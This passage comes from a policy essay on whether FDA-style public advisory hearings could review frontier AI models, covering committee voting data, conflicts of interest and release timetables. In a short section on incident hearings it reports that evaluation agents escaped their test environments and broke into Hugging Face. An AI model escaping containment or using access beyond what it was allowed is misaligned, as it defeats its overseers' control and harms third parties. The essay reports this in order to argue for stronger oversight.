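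A board like the one that reviewed the flu papers would be the quickest to set up, since it needs only members, secure copies and a developer willing to wait. Hong and colleagues used something similar for their biology trial. The H5N1 case suggests that officials should also appoint someone to argue against the developer, and should arrange access for people who need the secret details before promising it. But a developer in a hurry could ignore the board's advice. Journals and government funders gave the flu board influence over the virologists, and a company that pays for its own research and releases its own model doesn't depend on either.

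Adversarial review would benefit most from giving an opponent with a security clearance access to the evidence, but this is also the measure that depends most on a licensing law. Curran and Lyman read Duke's security proposal because Duke needed NRC's permission and the Atomic Energy Act gave their client a right to seek a hearing. Anthropic can invite METR to look at its records, but a critic whom Anthropic dislikes has no similar right to see them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, which would give critics a decision to contest. Even that wouldn't guarantee access. Mothers for Peace had a license to challenge and still couldn't get a closed hearing. Congress would have to give critics a legal right to a closed hearing and have someone other than the officials arguing the case decide who needs to know what.

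## Whether public argument improves the decision

Giving critics a right to challenge a developer's evidence would take time and money, so it matters whether FDA's public meetings have done much good. A meeting could change a decision without improving it, and the public might still distrust a better decision. Researchers have mostly counted how often FDA follows its committees' recommendations, and they know much less about whether the advice was sound.

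### How often FDA follows the vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings that FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, FDA had acted in line with 262 (88 percent) of the 298 votes the researchers could compare with its decisions.

| Subject of the vote | Votes FDA followed |
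|---|---|
| Approving a new drug | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Approving a new use for an existing drug | 51 of 57 (89%) |
| Taking a safety measure, such as adding a warning | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Withdrawing an accelerated approval | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because the committees and FDA both favored most of the 207 new drugs. The committees backed 147, and FDA eventually approved 162. If FDA had ignored the votes and picked 162 drugs at random, it would still have agreed with its committees about 62 percent of the time, which is well below the actual rate.

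Agreement between committee votes and FDA's decisions doesn't show that the committees influenced FDA. Reviewers and committee members study the same trials and will often reach the same conclusion separately. Daval and colleagues add that FDA might organize a meeting in a way that favors the decision it already wants. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing FDA staff's intentions before each meeting, but Daval and colleagues recorded only the votes and what FDA did afterward.

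FDA tends to send its hard cases to committees, which makes it difficult to compare drugs that had a public meeting with drugs that didn't. If the drugs with meetings later caused more injuries, the reason might be that FDA had been more worried about them from the start.

The timing of approvals is the best hint that committees influence FDA. When FDA approved a drug, it typically did so 74 days after a favorable vote or 700 days after an unfavorable one. Within a year, it had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs that committees had voted against. The delay may partly reflect weaker evidence, since companies often had to produce more. FDA approved all six drugs that lost a first vote and won a second. Camizestrant was unusual in being approved about four months after losing the vote, with no second meeting. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reported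 on a study that found only six approvals against a committee's vote in six years.

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Zhang, Schwartz and Ross looked at 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. FDA went against the committee 22 percent of the time. When it did, it tended to be slower than the committee both to approve products and to add safety measures. Zhang told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that FDA had not followed 13 of 27 votes on safety. In 12 of these, it did less than the committee wanted, usually because it took no action within a year.

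That is much worse than the 23 of 26 in the table. Daval and colleagues counted FDA actions through late 2022 and covered only drugs, which probably explains part of the gap. Both results could be true if FDA usually acts on a committee's safety advice but often takes more than a year to do so.

FDA has also been asking for advice less often, which gives committees fewer chances to influence its decisions. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. They suggest that FDA may have become choosier or found the meetings too much effort. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets their findings as showing that FDA uses committees for legitimacy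 and avoids them before controversial reversals. The vote counts are compatible with that motive but don't establish it.

### Cross-examination over Avastin and Makena

FDA's most adversarial meetings were about withdrawing approvals. When a company contested the withdrawal of an accelerated approval, FDA's regulations gave the company a hearing before an advisory committee. Up to three representatives each from the company and FDA's drug center could question anyone who presented, which neither side can do at an ordinary meeting. FDA also had to keep the staff who argued for withdrawal separate from the officials who advised the commissioner on the decision.

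Genentech used this procedure to defend Avastin, a cancer drug. In December 2007, a committee had voted 5 to 4 against approving it for metastatic breast cancer, but FDA granted accelerated approval anyway. Later trials found that Avastin delayed the cancer's progress less than it had in the first trial, and they found no gain in survival. Genentech and FDA's drug center argued over these results for two days in June 2011, and patients who believed Avastin was keeping them alive pleaded with the panel. All six voting members sided with the drug center. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the breast cancer approval that November.

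The narrow majority of 2007 now looks wise, which is some evidence that committees can improve on FDA's judgment. The 2011 hearing is weaker evidence, because the same committee had already voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in 2010 and the drug center had reached its decision. Genentech had a fair chance at the hearing to find a flaw in the case for withdrawal but didn't find one.

Two FDA panels voted on Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, after the same large trial had found no benefit. In 2019, the first voted 9 to 7 to pursue withdrawal. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and in October 2022, after three days of argument, the second voted 14 to 1 that Makena should come off the market. Cross-examination may have persuaded people, but the panel's membership had also changed, and members in 2019 could choose a compromise that let the company keep selling the drug while it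 ran another trial.

The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, about two and a half years after its drug center proposed doing so. Throughout that time, doctors could prescribe the drug even though it had failed its main test. In December 2022, Congress replaced the kind of hearing used for Makena with a quicker procedure. A future AI regulator could use the same kind of questioning without the delay, for instance by setting a time limit and suspending sales of the product until the hearing ended.

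### Who speaks from the public microphone

Public testimony could improve a decision by adding facts that the company and FDA have missed. Its value depends partly on who can afford to attend. Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019) review the research on this in *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*.

Abola and Prasad (2016) read the transcripts of 28 cancer drug meetings held between 2009 and 2014. Of the 103 speakers who were patients or represented patient groups, 31 disclosed a financial tie, such as a company paying for their travel or funding their organization. None of the speakers who declined to support approval reported a tie to the company whose drug was under review.

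McCoy and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern at 15 meetings on painkillers and anesthetics. Speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest had about six times the odds of supporting approval, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 29.

Neither result means that companies bought anyone's opinion. A company looking for speakers will invite patients who did well on its drug, and a sick person may need help with the airfare. But nobody pays the travel costs of patients who did badly. Public Citizen's *Letter Supporting the Strengthening of the Open Public Hearing*, a response to FDA's draft guidance of 2005, makes this point and counts 30 cases in two and a half years in which a company flew in a speaker. A committee that hears five patients describe their recovery has reason to ask how many others did badly and did not come.

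Public Citizen also found that only 63 percent of speakers made any disclosure statement, and 44 percent of those who did had a conflict. Disclosure seems to have become more common since. GAO found statements in 109 of 137 public presentations (80 percent) at opioid committee meetings between 2018 and 2025, and most of these speakers reported no ties. The two counts cover different committees, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

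FDA still encourages disclosure but does not require it. As its staff told GAO, the agency has less control over public speakers than over committee members. FDA would be wrong to bar patients from speaking because they accepted paid travel, but it could require them to disclose the travel without keeping anyone from speaking. Even a reminder may help. According to Public Citizen, 72 percent of speakers disclosed when the chair had announced the need to do so, compared with 58 percent when the chair had not.

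Public Citizen also wanted committee members to be able to ask speakers about their finances, which FDA's draft discouraged. Its letter describes a 2003 meeting at which a generic drug manufacturer turned down a place in the formal proceedings and then spoke at the public hearing. A panelist complained that the company's representative could lecture the committee and then sit down without defending his position.

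It isn't clear how much this testimony affects decisions. Zhang told RAPS that public speakers' statements were not associated with disagreement between FDA and its committees. But a speaker who swayed both the committee and the agency would leave the two in agreement, so this finding can't settle whether testimony matters.

### Conflicts of interest on the panel

FDA controls the membership of its committees much more closely. GAO examined the 17 meetings that its opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. FDA had sent members 496 invitations to these meetings, and its checks led to:

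- 15 recusals, in which a member stayed out of a meeting because of a conflict
- one waiver, for a member with a financial conflict whose expertise FDA said it needed
- seven authorizations, for members who might appear biased although they had no disqualifying financial interest

The waiver went to someone who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. FDA published the waiver before the meeting and announced it at the start. FDA did not publish the seven authorizations, and officials told GAO that government ethics regulations generally prevent them from doing so.

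Going by these numbers, serious conflicts seem to have been fairly rare, but outsiders can't check whether FDA set the right threshold. In 2019, FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts. It had not replaced that guidance by GAO's March 2026 report, although Congress had required it more than 13 years earlier. GAO recommended that FDA set a date for issuing new guidance and explain its current method in the meantime, and FDA's parent department agreed.

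A check of members' own finances can also miss money that goes to their organizations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent of the meetings, the money came from the company whose product was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties affected votes.

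They want FDA to finish its guidance on such ties, ask about them more clearly on its disclosure form, and publish the authorizations. The form currently covers these ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. Publishing the authorizations might require changing the ethics regulations, if FDA officials are right about what those regulations forbid.

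FDA picks temporary members for a particular meeting, so critics could also suspect it of using them to get the vote it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. FDA's eventual decision matched the temporary members' majority at 77 meetings and the permanent members' majority at 71, a difference small enough to be chance. A larger gap would be likely if FDA had been packing its panels with allies, so the result is mildly reassuring about the period up to 2021.

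### The peptide meeting

An FDA meeting in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that reassurance. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had to advise on whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, should be allowed to use seven peptides. Wellness clinics sell these short chains of amino acids as injections for purposes such as healing injuries. FDA had restricted the seven in 2023 over safety concerns.

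Earlier versions of the committee were made up mostly of academics and voted against several peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). The new members included a doctor whose clinics sell peptide injections and another who charges $500 for advice on peptides and hormones. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, had publicly supported wider access to peptides.

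FDA scientists opposed all seven peptides. For BPC-157, the best known, they found one trial in ulcerative colitis, the condition under discussion. The trial had 46 participants, gave the peptide as an enema, and had appeared only as a conference abstract. They found no human studies of a second peptide, KPV.

The committee backed BPC-157 by eight votes to six, with one abstention. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, reports that the yes votes came largely from members who represent or advise telehealth companies, which stand to profit. Over two days the committee endorsed six of the seven peptides but rejected emideltide, for which the evidence was especially weak.

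Members who voted yes argued that people were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers, and that a pharmacy would be safer. This is a serious argument because a pharmacy has to test its ingredients for contamination, but it would apply to almost any popular drug that FDA had not approved. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacologist who spoke at the public hearing, asked whether the government would also endorse making heroin because it would be cleaner than street heroin. She thought a large market was a reason to study a product first.

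Officials chose a panel with a stake in the result even though the process was public. FDA published the members' names 24 days before the meeting, reporters described their businesses, and the vote went ahead. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. *The perplexing promotion of peptides* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes Peter Lurie, who signed Public Citizen's letter two decades earlier and now heads another consumer group. Lurie said the committee would typically exclude people with a perceived financial interest in the outcome.

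The public hearing at least lets anyone compare the staff's analysis with the votes and the voters' businesses. ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) did this when it noted that six of the eight newest members run clinics offering peptides. The vote isn't binding, and FDA would have to go through a public rulemaking before adding any peptide to the list. Opponents could use the hearing record in that process or in court. If the same people had met in private, Kennedy could have announced that independent experts supported him, and nobody outside would have known how close the vote was.

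The meeting also seems inconsistent with the commissioner's effort, begun in April 2025, to remove nonvoting industry representatives from committees because of low public trust. Fifteen months after that effort began, people who sell peptides were voting on them as committee members.

### Panels outside the rules

FDA can also get public advice from its expert panels, which officials say the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover. The act requires a committee's members to represent a fair balance of views, so an official who avoids the act also avoids that requirement.

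FDA has streamed several of these panels online. In July 2025, one discussed antidepressants in pregnancy, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists complained that it was badly unbalanced. Another that month discussed hormone treatment for menopause, and FDA cited that panel in November when it moved to drop the most prominent warnings on those drugs. The panelists mostly agreed with each other, and nobody had the job of presenting the opposing case, as FDA's reviewers do before a committee, so the broadcasts did little to test the evidence.

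FDA began a drive to recruit new advisory committee members in September 2026. More members could let it hold more meetings and replace people who have conflicts of interest. But the new members could also form a larger version of the peptide panel. Much depends on who appoints them and whether FDA publishes its reasons.

### Voting and group dynamics

Even a well-chosen panel can reason badly as a group. The consulting firm McKinsey suggested that a few influential members may sway the others, and that this "herding effect" could be stronger when members vote aloud one after another. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, has also raised concerns about group dynamics on the panels.

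It is difficult to tell from votes alone whether public argument improves the decision. Members are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument, such as a statistician's explanation that a trial was too small, but the vote might look the same if they had deferred to a famous professor who was merely confident.

One remedy would be to have committees discuss the evidence without voting, which would also discourage reporters from reducing a complicated debate to a score. Defenders of voting reply that a vote makes each member commit to an answer, and that without one, FDA could pick the comments it liked from a long discussion and describe them as the committee's view. They seem to have the better argument, particularly because FDA's guidance already recommends that members vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterward. All nine members who voted on camizestrant, three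 in favor and six against, had to explain their votes.

The wording of the question FDA puts to a committee deserves as much attention. Daval and colleagues found that FDA phrased questions about approval in many different ways, and they couldn't tell how this had influenced the votes. For two cancer drugs, FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of a trial. Both committees said it should, but FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived. FDA could cheaply publish a draft of each question and let the company and outsiders comment on it.

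### Whether people trust the result

The IBM Center for The Business of Government, which publishes research on public management, argues that independent advice in an open forum can strengthen trust in an agency and make its decisions more credible. FDA evidently agrees. Daval and colleagues note that it publicly cited supportive committee votes when it authorized the COVID-19 vaccine for children and when it acted against Makena.

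There is little direct evidence for this. Daval and colleagues mention polls showing that trust in FDA has fallen since the pandemic, a period when the agency also held fewer meetings. So much else happened in those years that the decline is almost no evidence of the meetings' effect. A proper test would present the same decision to similar groups of people, some with the record of a hearing and some without, and compare how much they trusted the decision.

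A public vote can also damage trust. In 2021, FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after a committee had voted almost unanimously against it, and the contrast made the backlash worse. If the committee had met in private, FDA might have kept a better reputation than it deserved. A regulator that wants to be trusted for good reasons has to accept that some hearings will embarrass it.

### Which findings apply to AI

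The 88 percent agreement rate probably wouldn't carry over to a panel on frontier models. FDA and its committees share decades of experience with clinical trials and broadly agree on how to interpret them. Researchers have no comparable agreement on how to interpret dangerous-capability evaluations. A new AI regulator with few experts might follow its panel almost every time because it couldn't do its own analysis, or might ignore a panel whose members contradicted one another.

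The fall in the number of meetings is more likely to recur. An AI regulator would also be tempted to skip a hearing that takes months of work and might go badly, and a developer eager to release its model would encourage it to do so. This strengthens the case for specifying in law when a hearing must be held.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage in reviews of frontier AI than at FDA. A cancer committee can draw on thousands of oncologists, most of whom have no stake in the drug under review. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for one of a few developers, own shares in one, or depend on one for research money or computing power. If a regulator excluded them all, it might lose expertise it needed. Instead, it could seat them without a vote, as FDA does with industry representatives, so that voting members could question them. The disclosure form should explicitly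 cover shares, grants and free access to models, including support that goes to a member's organization.

The peptide meeting suggests that an official who wants a particular answer shouldn't choose the panel. Congress could divide the appointments among several bodies, give members fixed terms, and bar new appointments once the regulator has announced a hearing. These rules would make a panel harder to pack at short notice, though they wouldn't guarantee good advice.

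Public speakers at an AI hearing should have to disclose their funding too. The regulator could pay travel costs for people with different experiences of a model, so that the developer's satisfied customers aren't the only ones who can afford to come.

An AI regulator could collect the evidence that is missing for FDA. Its staff could write down and seal their provisional decision before each hearing, and panel members could do the same before the discussion started. After the final decision, the regulator would publish both. Researchers could then count how often a hearing changed anyone's mind, and later check whether the changes were for the better.

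## Whether a hearing fits an AI release schedule

A hearing can change a decision only if it happens before the decision, and AI developers release models quickly. FDA asks sponsors who want redactions to submit their papers 42 business days (about 58 calendar days) before a meeting, or 22 business days (about 30 calendar days) before if the whole document can be public. Under the June 2026 order, the US government's voluntary review of a frontier model lasts at most 30 calendar days, which usually include 21 or 22 business days.

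FDA's timetable for redacted papers is therefore nearly twice as long as the government's entire review, and its timetable for fully public papers barely fits. Under the timetable for fully public papers, if a developer handed over its papers on a Monday, the hearing would fall on a Wednesday 30 days later, just as the review ended. The regulator would have no time to consider the panel's advice. FDA took 127 days to announce its decision after the camizestrant meeting.

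Even the shorter timetable is based on officials not having to check the sponsor's document for trade secrets, but an AI regulator would still have to check for hazardous details.

The 90 days in the May draft of the order would have been long enough for FDA's full 11-week process. They contain about 64 business days, which would have left about nine for a decision. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. BGR says some in the industry wanted 14 days, which would have contained only ten business days.

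### How long developers wait now

Thirty days is more than most outside testers get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so some dates may be wrong. The first three rows below come from that list.

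| Model | What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR's first access to release | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Biology tests by the evaluator SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Limited preview to public launch | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | News of a slowdown to first release | 27 days |

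OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it after the White House approved it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. OpenAI itself decided to slow Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported in August. These periods cover different things, but none is close to 58 days.

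Short access has already limited what testers can conclude. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the testers would have needed much more time to develop the experiments. Under the European Union's code of practice, which miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If testers took 20 business days of the US review, a day or two would remain for a hearing.

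Developers also release new models faster than FDA could schedule meetings about them. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models on an index that combines over 50 benchmarks. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models successively held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within 54 days in the spring of 2026. If each had required an 11-week process before release, preparations for all three hearings would have overlapped.

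In July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) congratulated four companies on a "remarkable eight days" of launches. A hearing for every major model would be unrealistic at that pace, especially since FDA has been holding fewer committee meetings even for drugs. A regulator could instead reserve hearings for models that reach a new level of danger. Astra would have qualified because it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A later model with similar results could rely on the earlier hearing.

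### A timetable for one model

Suppose a developer called Cedar has a model that may be its first to reach that level. The regulator wants to hold a hearing and reach a decision within 22 business days. It might proceed like this:

| Business day | What happens | FDA's practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cedar hands over the model, its test results, and full and redacted briefing documents; the regulator announces the hearing | FDA tells the sponsor 55 business days ahead |
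| 2–6 | Cedar and officials settle the redactions | 14 business days |
| 2–10 | Reviewers repeat the most important tests and write their own document | The guidance sets no period |
| 11 | The panel gets both full documents, a week and a half before the hearing | At least 14 business days before |
| 11–12 | Cedar checks the reviewers' document for secrets | About a week, including FDA's final decision |
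| 13 | The regulator posts the public versions | At least 2 full business days before |
| 18 | The panel holds the hearing and votes | |
| 19–22 | The regulator decides and publishes its reasons | 127 calendar days for camizestrant |

This only works if the regulator and Cedar do much of the work beforehand. The regulator must already have appointed the panel and checked its members for conflicts of interest. It must also have agreed with Cedar on the tests and on which kinds of detail to remove, so that officials can check the document against a list. Cedar must finish its own tests before day 1.

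The reviewers lose the most from the shorter schedule. In nine business days they could rerun automated hacking tests, but not a trial like Hong and colleagues', in which participants had up to 39 laboratory sessions. For such a trial, they would have to rely on Cedar's data or start months earlier. Panel members would also have half as long to read the documents and ask for the data behind them.

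A court could hardly settle a dispute over redactions in five days, so disputed passages would have to stay secret until after the decision. That would give Cedar a reason to dispute any passage that might embarrass it.

The public would get four full business days with the evidence, compared with two at FDA. But people would have only about three weeks' notice of the hearing, so some speakers might not be able to travel. An online hearing would help. The Code of Federal Regulations already lets a committee meet by conference call when there isn't time to gather in one place, though such meetings are expected to be brief.

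Cedar might gain some time by releasing the model in stages. The government's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and Levi and colleagues expect this limited release to come before the public one. If the limited release lasted 13 days, as GPT-5.6's preview did, the panel could meet during that time and hear from partners who had used the model. But those partners would already have the model when the panel gave its advice.

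A harder problem is that Cedar may still be changing the model. FDA bars a sponsor from adding anything new to redacted papers in the last 28 business days before a meeting, but developers often adjust a model's safeguards until just before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Under FDA's rule, a panel could have spent a day discussing safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced.

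Cedar's panel could instead focus on what the model can do without its safeguards, which should change less in the final weeks. The reviewers would retest the safeguards just before release and publish whether they still worked as well as Cedar had told the panel. If they worked much worse, the regulator would have to delay the release or call the panel back.

### Other times to hold a hearing

A regulator doesn't have to hold its hearings just before a release. Three other arrangements would cause less delay, but each would miss something.

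| When the panel meets | Delay to releases | What it could miss | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| To set test methods and risk thresholds for a class of models | None | Surprises in a particular model | Covered if the thresholds apply before internal use |
| After a release or an incident | None | Harm that nobody can undo | Covered only after something goes wrong and someone reports it |
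| When reviewers and the developer disagree | Only for disputed models | Mistakes that both sides make | Covered if reviewers test before internal use |

FDA consults committees on general matters such as trial design and the monitoring of products after approval. The rule on closing meetings, reproduced by FindLaw, ordinarily bars the agency from closing a discussion of general test protocols for a class of drugs. The agency also tries to post papers that contain no secrets more than two business days before a meeting. A hearing on how to test AI models could therefore be open and unhurried.

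Such a panel could decide how many times testers should try to get past a safeguard before concluding that it works. It could also settle the argument over Birch's safe experiment, where the measured gain was above the company's limit but the true gain might have been below it. That argument is much easier to settle fairly before anyone knows which answer would delay a product.

FDA agreed to the design of AstraZeneca's camizestrant trial in 2021, but five years later its reviewers objected to the comparison the trial made. If an advisory committee had held a public hearing on how to test early switching, somebody might have noticed the problem before AstraZeneca screened 3,300 patients.

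The White House has kept its review framework secret, as Forlini reported, so outsiders have had no chance to question its methods. A panel could still discuss which kinds of AI ability should count as dangerous without seeing the classified tests.

Class-level hearings can't cover problems that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after they found new kinds of failure that the pre-release evaluations had missed. The company then used those failures to build new evaluations. A panel that met once a year might still be recommending the old ones.

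A panel that meets after a release or an incident can use evidence of what happened. Developers may also have fixed the relevant flaws by then, so more of the evidence can be public. The panel could meet quickly, since FDA's rules allow less than 15 days' notice in an emergency. Such short notice would have suited the Fable 5 dispute, which began three days after the model's release. But a hearing can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, or stop an outbreak that has begun.

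An incident hearing could also cover models that no customer has used. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from their test environments at least three times over three weeks in the summer, and in one case broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. A panel that met only for releases would have had no reason to meet after the break-in.

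According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Government reviewers could examine the model at the same point. They would probably have to do so privately, because a public notice would reveal the model to rivals and thieves, possibly months before its release.

Holding hearings only when reviewers and the developer disagree would save time on the easy cases and give the panel a clear question. But if FDA and AstraZeneca had agreed about camizestrant, even wrongly, the pharmacist Ming-Hei Tai would have had no hearing to speak at. Reviewers who were short of staff or under pressure from the White House might also keep their doubts to themselves.

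The June order has no step that makes a disagreement official. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's response and leaves developers little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. A hearing rule would need a deadline for both sides to state their positions in writing. It could also let an accredited outside evaluator call for a hearing. Under such a rule, METR could have asked for one when it thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, whether or not Anthropic was about to release anything.

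Of the three kinds of hearing, class-level hearings fit the release schedule best and seem the easiest to start with. They would also make hearings on disputes and incidents quicker, because the panel could use methods that had already been agreed. They would have to include internal use, since a threshold that applies only at release would not cover the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face.

### Whether the delay is worth it

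Opponents of a longer review argue that delay harms safety as well as business. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". In the fuller statement carried by Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview*, it complained that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders as well as from developers and businesses.

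Delaying a model's release for a hearing can hurt defenders. A hospital that waits a month for a better tool keeps running software with flaws the tool might have found, and an attacker may be using another model in the meantime. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this harm, but mainly for organizations important enough to be chosen. Delay could also encourage a developer to use its best model internally for longer, and a release hearing wouldn't cover that use.

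How much a delay hurts a developer's competitive position depends on which rivals also have to wait. If all American developers faced the same review, none would fall behind another because of it, but foreign developers could keep releasing models. First place changes hands about every seven weeks, so a 27-day delay uses up more than half of a typical lead, and an 11-week delay could use up all of it.

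OpenAI's recent pauses suggest that a leading company can tolerate a delay of about a month. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its AI development for two weeks, its first pause over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It released Astra about four weeks after news that it was slowing the model down. In late September it held back another release over security worries, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be late.

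There is less evidence about Anthropic. The company tightened its controls over biology much as OpenAI did, The Next Web reports, and it first gave its Mythos model only to a limited group of organizations. Neither step shows how long a delay the company could tolerate.

Both companies also set these limits themselves and could lift them at any time, which makes a delay easier to accept. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that laboratories need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, warns that neither company is guaranteed to take that time, partly because of market pressure.

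Toner's argument counts against both a rigid 30-day limit and a compulsory 11-week wait. Cedar's regulator could finish early if the test results were clear and extend the review if they weren't. It could also run the hearing process while Cedar strengthened its safeguards, so the two delays overlapped. Astra's 27 days would have been almost enough for the timetable above if OpenAI had had its evidence ready on the first day.

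OpenAI's August pause also supports setting thresholds in advance. Fortune reports that the company's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so its managers weren't inventing a rule while a valuable product waited. But OpenAI wrote that policy and can rewrite it. A threshold that a public panel had discussed and a regulator had then adopted would be harder to change when a rival was about to take the lead.
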